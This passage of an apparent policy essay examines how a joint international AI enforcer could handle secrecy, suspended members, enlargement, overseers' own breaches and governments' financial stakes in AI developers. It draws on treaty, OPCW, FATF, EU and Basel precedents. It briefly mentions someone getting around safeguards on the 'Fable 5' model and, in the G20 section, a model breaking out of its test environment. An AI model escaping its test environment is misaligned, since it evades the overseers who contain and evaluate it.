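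A shared secure site would let more people examine the evidence. In 2016 members of the German parliament could read drafts of a planned trade deal with the United States in a guarded room, two hours at a time and without their phones. Many of them found this inadequate, and an AI case would be harder to follow than a trade agreement. Officials would need days, technical help and a computer to repeat the test on. In June 2026 a site like this could have let French and Japanese testers watch somebody get around the safeguards on Fable 5. They might have agreed with the order or proposed something milder.

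Secure sites and cleared experts both work best when the secret is narrow, such as one method of attack. They would not help members that have no vote, like most of those in the MIRI draft, because those governments could read all the evidence and still have no say in deciding what it showed.

### What happened after Russia lost its seats

In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, through an election rather than a formal suspension. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the three seats open to Eastern Europe, and Russia came fourth. Russia remains a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and is still bound by all its obligations.

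One vote in 41 rarely changes the council's decisions. The council approved its 2020 deadline for Syria with one vote more than it needed, and if a government that favoured the deadline had held Russia's seat, the margin would have been two. The fall of Assad explains far better than Russia's absence why the council's dealings with Syria have gone much better since 2023.

Russia's loss of its seat has made no visible difference to inspections of the country. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine. The OPCW later confirmed that samples provided by Ukraine contained a riot-control gas that the convention bans in war. But nobody has demanded a challenge inspection of a Russian site, and the team that names perpetrators can do so only for attacks in Syria.

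The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia must still follow the standards and pay its dues, and it still belongs to the regional body that evaluates its neighbours. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the task force to put Russia on the blacklist. Even with Russia suspended, the members, who decide by consensus, have not agreed, reportedly because China, India and other states friendly to Russia objected.

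There is little evidence that either body works better without Russia. The other members no longer had to work alongside a state they regarded as an aggressor, which may have been worthwhile in itself. The task force lost Russian officials' help in writing standards and assessing other countries, and some of its influence over Russian banks. Because it suspended Russia over a war and not over money laundering, Russia can't get its seat back by supervising its banks better. Syria, by contrast, knew what it had to do to recover its votes in the OPCW, although it didn't do it until it had a new government.

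The task force was right to keep Russia's duties in place. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022. Six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and Russians could not bring cases about later abuses to the court in Strasbourg. A joint enforcer that expelled a state could likewise lose its right to inspect developers based there.

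Even a milder suspension could weaken inspections if the home state retaliates. In the earlier enforcement-chain example, a breach had a 14% chance of ending in a penalty. Suppose suspending the home state removes one opponent and raises the chance of a decision from 50% to 60%, but its government then obstructs inspectors and the chance of access falls from 80% to 50%. The chance of a penalty drops to about 10%. The suspension makes a penalty more likely only if the chance of access stays above 67%.

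Suspended states can also join other bodies. Russia was among WAICO's first signatories, and Iran and Myanmar, two of the three countries on the task force's blacklist, are members too. They may well have joined anyway, but WAICO gives them a say in AI rules that Western bodies are unlikely to offer.

### Starting small and adding members later

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group that starts with the governments most eager to cooperate, and admits others as they become willing, can end up with deeper rules than a group that admits everyone at the start. Reluctant governments that join at the start help write the first rules and keep them weak.

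An invented example shows how the order can matter. Nine states are deciding how many inspections a year each should accept. Four want at least eight. The other five prefer five, four, three, two and one, respectively. Any decision needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes.

If all nine members begin together, four is the highest number of inspections that six of them will support, so the rule is four. If the four keen members begin alone, they agree on eight. The other five join later because membership brings trade or technology that is worth the trouble. All five would like fewer inspections, but changing the rule takes six votes, so it stays at eight.

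The advantage depends on the voting rule and on the newcomers wanting to join when the number is eight. If a simple majority of five could change the number, the newcomers would cut it to five, the number all nine would have reached if they had started together.

The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six members to 27 today, and each newcomer had to accept the laws already in force. Its first enlargement shows what can go wrong. In June 1970, on the day they opened membership talks with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, the six founders agreed to give members' fishing boats equal access to one another's waters. All four applicants had rich fishing grounds. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined anyway, but Norwegians voted against membership in 1972, partly because of fishing.

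The nuclear record fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less well. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that tested a bomb before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. It calls the treaty discriminatory and has never signed it. China tested early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, but it still didn't join until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

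China can accept other countries' rules when it gains enough. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, after 15 years of negotiations, because it wanted secure access to foreign markets. An AI coalition would have less to offer a country that already has its own frontier developers, and 15 years is a very long time in AI. A coalition that starts small has a better chance of bringing in countries like Indonesia or Brazil, which need foreign technology and have no leading developer to protect.

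Founders could reduce the risk of rejection by showing outsiders the draft rules before adopting them. Chinese experts, for example, could comment on test methods without seeing anyone's models or having a vote. The founders would then learn whether China objected to a particular threshold, which they might change, or to all foreign inspection, in which case they would gain nothing by waiting for China.

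It is hard to tell from past agreements which approach works better. Researchers could compare how much bodies that started small and bodies that started large changed their members' behaviour, but keen founders might have made demanding rules whatever the body's size, and small bodies that never attracted new members are easy to overlook. Better evidence would come from what states do about AI. If several WAICO members asked to join the testing network and accepted its existing methods, that would support starting small. If they adopted separate standards from Shanghai instead, the network's founders would have been wrong to expect others to follow.

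## Do the overseers' own breaches weaken their authority?

Most EU governments were late to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. If the Commission fined a company for submitting documents late, the company might ask why it has to meet deadlines that governments miss. The company could be arguing that the accusation is less likely to be true because the accuser has done the same, or that an accuser who breaks rules will probably apply them unevenly.

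Arguing that an accusation is false because the accuser has done the same thing is usually a fallacy, known as *tu quoque* ("you too"). An overseer that misses its own deadlines can still be right that a developer's documents are late. The accuser's past is relevant to whether an accusation is true only when others have to take its word for something, and then past false accusations matter much more than past breaches of the same kind. After 2003, for example, governments had good reason to doubt American claims about hidden weapons because the weapons in Iraq had not existed, not because the United States had weapons of its own.

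The claim that enforcement is unfair can be sound even when every accusation is true. Suppose developers in countries allied with an overseer commit ten breaches, and developers in other countries also commit ten. The overseer pursues two of the allied breaches and nine of the others, and proves all 11 cases. A breach by an allied developer then has a 20% chance of leading to a case, compared with 90% for a breach by a foreign competitor. The allied developer has little to fear, and the competitor's government can reasonably see the rules as a weapon against its companies.

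How the other members respond to a member's breach shows more about a joint body's fairness than the breach itself does. If they punish it as they would anyone else's, that is evidence that the rules apply to everyone.

### Why governments put up with some hypocrisy

Powerful states often preach rules they don't always keep. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, studied this problem in a state with no equal, such as the United States after the Cold War. Other countries decide whether such a state's power is legitimate, so it has to justify its actions by principles they share. It also builds institutions, which develop rules and habits it can't easily control. When its interests conflict with the principles it professes, it is tempted to keep preaching them while acting against them. Finnemore argues that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the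 state's legitimacy, but that judicious hypocrisy can help it combine ideals with interests. Even principles it often breaks can have lasting effects, and she thinks American support for democracy and human rights has had such effects.

Other governments tolerate some hypocrisy because complete consistency would be worse. Farrell and Finnemore argue in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs* that a world in which the United States refused to work with any leader whose country did bad things would be unworkable and probably dangerous. American presidents have instead pretended not to notice what key allies were doing. This works only while they can deny the gap between words and deeds. Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) quotes an earlier essay by the same two scholars, who thought exposure might eventually force the United States to practise what it preached.

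An AI inspectorate would make it harder to pretend to follow the rules, because its job would be to record who follows them. That gives governments that rely on quiet exceptions one more reason to keep inspectors out. A government that openly rejects international control, as President Trump's does, can't be hypocritical about it, so the charge of hypocrisy applies mostly to governments that ask for common rules.

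A charge of hypocrisy doesn't hurt everyone equally. Millar (2024) argues in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* that hypocrisy, and criticism of it, work differently for different actors. One of her examples is rich countries that want poorer ones to burn less fossil fuel without addressing their own much larger contribution to climate change. The leading AI countries would face the same complaint if they asked latecomers to respect a training limit that their own models had passed years before.

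### What surveys have found

Chow and Levin tested what happens when an accused government replies that its accuser has done the same, in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*. In 2021 they showed 2,452 American adults two invented stories. In one, a foreign government secretly funded a candidate in a French election, and in the other it mistreated refugees. In both, the United States criticised the government and promised to punish it. Some people then read that the government had no comment, while others read that it had pointed to American misconduct and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the claim.

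| What the accused pointed to | Fall in approval of the American criticism | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, similar American conduct | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar conduct decades ago | 13 points | 9 points |
| Torture of terrorism suspects, an unrelated matter | 7 points | No clear change |

The reply worked about as well for Germany as for Russia. The election story presented the offence as a fact, so people had little reason to doubt it. They seem to have doubted the accuser's motives instead. Chow and Levin trace nearly a third of the lost approval to a weaker belief that the United States was genuinely committed to the principle it was defending.

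*Waving the Banner of Democracy* quotes Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, who claimed that there was "strength" in confronting one's own failings openly. A follow-up experiment with 3,200 Americans partly supports him. The US government regained 11 points of approval when it answered that it had investigated and improved its treatment of refugees, but no answer helped in the election story. Chow and Levin suggest that Americans are more open to such answers on human rights than on national security. That is bad news for AI overseers, since governments increasingly treat AI as a security matter.

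These were Americans judging their own government. An AI body would also have to persuade people in countries that side with neither Washington nor Beijing. For *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. They reminded everyone that Russia had invaded Ukraine. They told some people that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others that the International Criminal Court had.

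People who read the American accusation were less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. The court's accusation changed little on average, but it moved some groups in opposite directions. Among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, the average estimate of the chance that Russia was guilty rose from about 62% to 65%. Among people who distrusted the court and already thought Russia guilty, it fell from about 77% to 74%. The accusations also raised trust in the court and lowered trust in the United States.

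The effects are small, and Chaudoin and Lim measured how much people trusted the accuser, which may depend on many things besides its record. But people in all four countries trusted the court more than they trusted the United States, by five points in India and 18 in Turkey, although only South Africa belongs to the court. A body can apparently earn some trust even in countries that never joined. Chaudoin and Lim also describe an experiment by Morse and Pratt in which replies from the accused made people less willing to punish the accused, and rebuttals by an international organisation partly reversed that effect. Both findings suggest that a joint enforcer's secretariat should announce breaches and answer the accused itself, rather than leave either job to Washington or Beijing.

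Governments may care less about hypocrisy than their citizens do. A commentary in War on the Rocks found little evidence that anger at American double standards decided which countries supported Ukraine, whatever their governments said in public. If that is right, a country's dependence on American chips would sway its vote on an American developer more than American hypocrisy would.

### The deficit rules that France and Germany broke

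In the 1990s Germany pressed for strict limits on government borrowing because it feared other countries would spend too freely once they shared a currency. Each member had to keep its yearly deficit below 3% of GDP, and a euro country that repeatedly exceeded the limit could face a fine.

By 2003 Germany and France were both over the EU's deficit limit. The European Commission recommended putting them on notice, the last step before penalties. On 25 November the finance ministers declined to do so and put the proceedings on hold. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. Portugal had gone over the limit two years earlier and cut its spending to get back under it, and it now had reason to regret complying.

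The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's highest court annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the proceedings and set softer terms of their own. The court also ruled that it could not review their failure to adopt the recommendations. Neither country paid a fine. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules to allow more excuses and more time.

After the euro crisis, EU governments tightened their deficit rules again. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends stands unless a weighted majority of governments votes against it, a milder version of reverse consensus. In July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, which exposed them to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission proposed setting both fines at zero, and the ministers agreed. There was a good case for leniency, since both countries had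 been through deep recessions. But weeks earlier Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, had said "because it is France" to explain why that country kept getting more time.

The reform made it harder for ministers to block a fine, so the Commission showed the leniency instead. No government has ever paid a fine for running too large a deficit. It is hard to say how much the events of 2003 contributed to this, since the 2008 financial crisis would have pushed most countries over the limit anyway, and nobody wants to fine a government that is short of money.

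The episode strongly supports the claim about fairness, because two of the accused were also judges. A joint enforcer for AI would need a stricter voting rule, because if American and Chinese developers both faced cases in the same month, each government could sit out its own company's case, as required, and still vote to protect the other's company.

### Late and exempt powers in the weapons treaties

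The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their chemical weapons by 2012 at the latest. The United States had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes and had destroyed about 90% of it by that deadline. It destroyed its last chemical weapon in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The final 10% or so took longer partly because people living near the depots objected to burning the weapons, and Congress made the army find other methods.

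International inspectors watched the United States destroy its chemical weapons, and Washington reported its delays. In December 2011, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 101 to 1 to let countries that were behind schedule continue under closer reporting, with only Iran against. Russia, which was also late, announced in September 2017 that it had finished, and President Vladimir Putin criticised the Americans for missing their deadlines. Nine months later, members still voted, over Russia's opposition, to let inspectors name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

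The American delay was easy to criticize but apparently changed few votes. Hardly anyone thought the United States planned to keep the weapons, because inspectors could see it destroying them. Putin's boast seemed much less convincing by the time of the vote, because Britain had blamed Russia for the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers from safeguards. This is a double standard but not a breach, since every member agreed to it on joining. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than 50 years later, they all still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more.

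The other members have complained loudly but mostly kept the rules. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters still stayed in the older treaty and went on admitting inspectors. The resentment did more damage when the IAEA asked for new powers. Brazil, for instance, has refused to sign the Additional Protocol until the nuclear powers do more to disarm. An AI body that exempted the leading countries might therefore keep its members but find it very hard to add rules later, which it would often need to do.

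The United States partly answered the complaint. In 1967, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American plants to the IAEA too, except those with direct national security significance. The other four exempt states later made their own offers. The agency visits only a few of these plants, since checking the civilian reactors of a country that is allowed to build bombs proves little. A national security exception would cover far more in AI, because the same model can serve both a bank and an army.

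### Grading the regulators

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the Commission handles personal data. In March 2024 it found that the Commission had broken the EU's privacy rules in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission's contract with Microsoft didn't specify clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect and why, and the Commission had not properly protected data that left Europe. The supervisor gave it until December 2024 to comply. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

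A company facing an AI Act fine can still bring up the Commission's own breach. The Commission can answer that the breach was caught and fixed, as the US government did about refugees in Chow and Levin's experiment. Its answer should be more believable because an independent supervisor confirmed the fix. But the treatment wasn't equal. The case took four years and ended without a fine, and the supervisor can fine an EU institution at most €500,000 a year, while a large company can owe billions for breaking the equivalent rules.

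The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Since 2012, teams from other members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the standards and published one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

In December 2014 the assessors gave the European Union's capital rules the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", although nine EU countries sat on the committee. They objected most to an exemption that let banks hold less capital against some derivatives, mainly those traded with ordinary companies, pension funds and governments. They graded the United States "largely compliant" at the same time.

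The Union kept the exemption, arguing that without it businesses would pay more to insure themselves against swings in prices and interest rates. It also extended a discount on the capital banks must hold against loans to small businesses, which the assessors had criticised as another departure. The grade seems to have done European banks very little harm, and the Union tolerated it much as the United States has tolerated its bad marks on company ownership. The reviews had more effect before publication. China and Brazil each corrected dozens of rules during their assessments, which earned them better grades.

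Public grading therefore works best on faults that are easy to fix. It would still be worth copying for AI, because it gives outsiders figures they can use to check whether enforcement is fair. The Basel reviews mostly compare written rules, but an AI body could also measure conduct, such as how many days inspectors wait to enter a site after requesting access, and whether governments enforce penalties against their own developers as quickly as against foreign ones.

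### The governments that signed both texts

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) says they promote investing in research, bringing inventions to market and enabling trusted adoption. Nineteen days later, several G20 members signed the Call for a new international institution. The list of signatories published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and, for the European Union, the president of the Commission.

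Stan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, that a White House official had said the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies. But the principles don't rule such bodies out, and the G20 text even promotes "voluntary international cooperation", so signing both texts was not a plain contradiction.

South Africa has an even simpler defence, because it probably had no say in the principles. Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) reported in April that the United States had refused to accredit it for G20 meetings, which in effect shut it out for the rest of the year. The European Union did not suddenly change its position either. Straight after the ministers' meeting, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that governments needed to work together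 on the threat from rogue AI models, according to Business Standard.

The two texts conflict somewhat. The Call proposes mandatory testing that would apply across industries and take time, while the principles favor rules for each industry and warn about delay. But the principles also allow new rules to fill gaps in existing law, and a model that breaks out of its test environment is a fair example of such a gap.

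The positions are compatible, but largely because both texts are vague. A government could sign both without deciding whether to let a foreign inspector into a data centre. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Florida in December. If they adopted a version that excluded new international bodies, those who had signed the Call would contradict themselves.

Canada's case is different because it involves money. Shortly before Canada signed the Paris declaration on AI safety in November, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, Global News reported. Cohere also endorsed the declaration. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Cohere and the government funding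 it may therefore both help design the tests that Cohere's models have to pass.

The government's investment in Cohere creates a conflict of interest, which would matter if the company broke a rule. Carney presented the investment as a way to stop strangers elsewhere from deciding the future of AI, so the government values Cohere for more than its share price. The investment doesn't contradict the declaration, which doesn't call for an end to AI funding. Governments routinely pay for railways and enforce safety rules on them.

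The conflict would affect some penalties more than others. Suppose a government owns 10% of a developer worth $20 billion. A $600 million fine would cost the government about $60 million, which it would hardly notice. An order to withdraw the developer's main model might halve the company's value, which would cost the government $1 billion and embarrass the ministers who chose the investment. Such a government might readily accept fines but resist exclusion from markets, the penalty developers fear most.

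### Members with money in AI companies

Canada is not the only government with a stake in AI. Norway, whose prime minister helped launch the Call, owns about 1% of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet through its sovereign wealth fund. State investors from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose leaders also signed, have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. France's public investment bank has backed Mistral, and Chinese local governments have backed Zhipu. A joint enforcer that turned away every government with a stake in AI would lose many of the members it most needs.

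It could instead match its requirements to the tie.

| Member's tie to developers | Likely bias | What the body could require |
|---|---|---|
| Small shares in many companies, like Norway's | Against penalties that hurt the whole industry | Publish the holdings |
| A large investment in one company, like Canada's | Towards that company and against its competitors | Publish the terms, and take no part in cases about the company or its close competitors |
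| Military or intelligence contracts | Towards keeping a supplier in business | Disclose that the contracts exist, and take no part in cases about the supplier |
| A state laboratory | Towards hiding its own breaches | Accept the same inspections as private companies, by other members' nationals |

The table should include competitors because a government with a stake in Cohere could gain if the body shut OpenAI out of a market. But too many withdrawals would leave the decision to a few members. On a board of 15, seven might have large investments in one developer or another. If all seven withdrew from a case, five votes would make a majority of the remaining eight, and a powerful home state would have fewer governments to pressure. The rule should therefore apply only to large stakes and to companies that compete directly.

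Inside each country, officials who invest in a developer should not also supervise it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, similarly requires members to keep their nuclear regulators effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan belonged to the convention, but its regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted the industry until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Members had been reviewing each other's reports every three years, but the reviews did not persuade Japan to change. An AI body would need to check who appoints a regulator, who pays for it and whether it has ever ruled against a company its government owns.

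A government could also offer its own developer for inspection before demanding access to others, as Johnson did with American nuclear plants. Canada could invite foreign testers to examine Cohere's models and publish their findings. Cohere is much smaller than the leading American developers, so the tests might reveal little about the most dangerous models, but they would show whether Canada accepts an unwelcome finding about a company it has funded.
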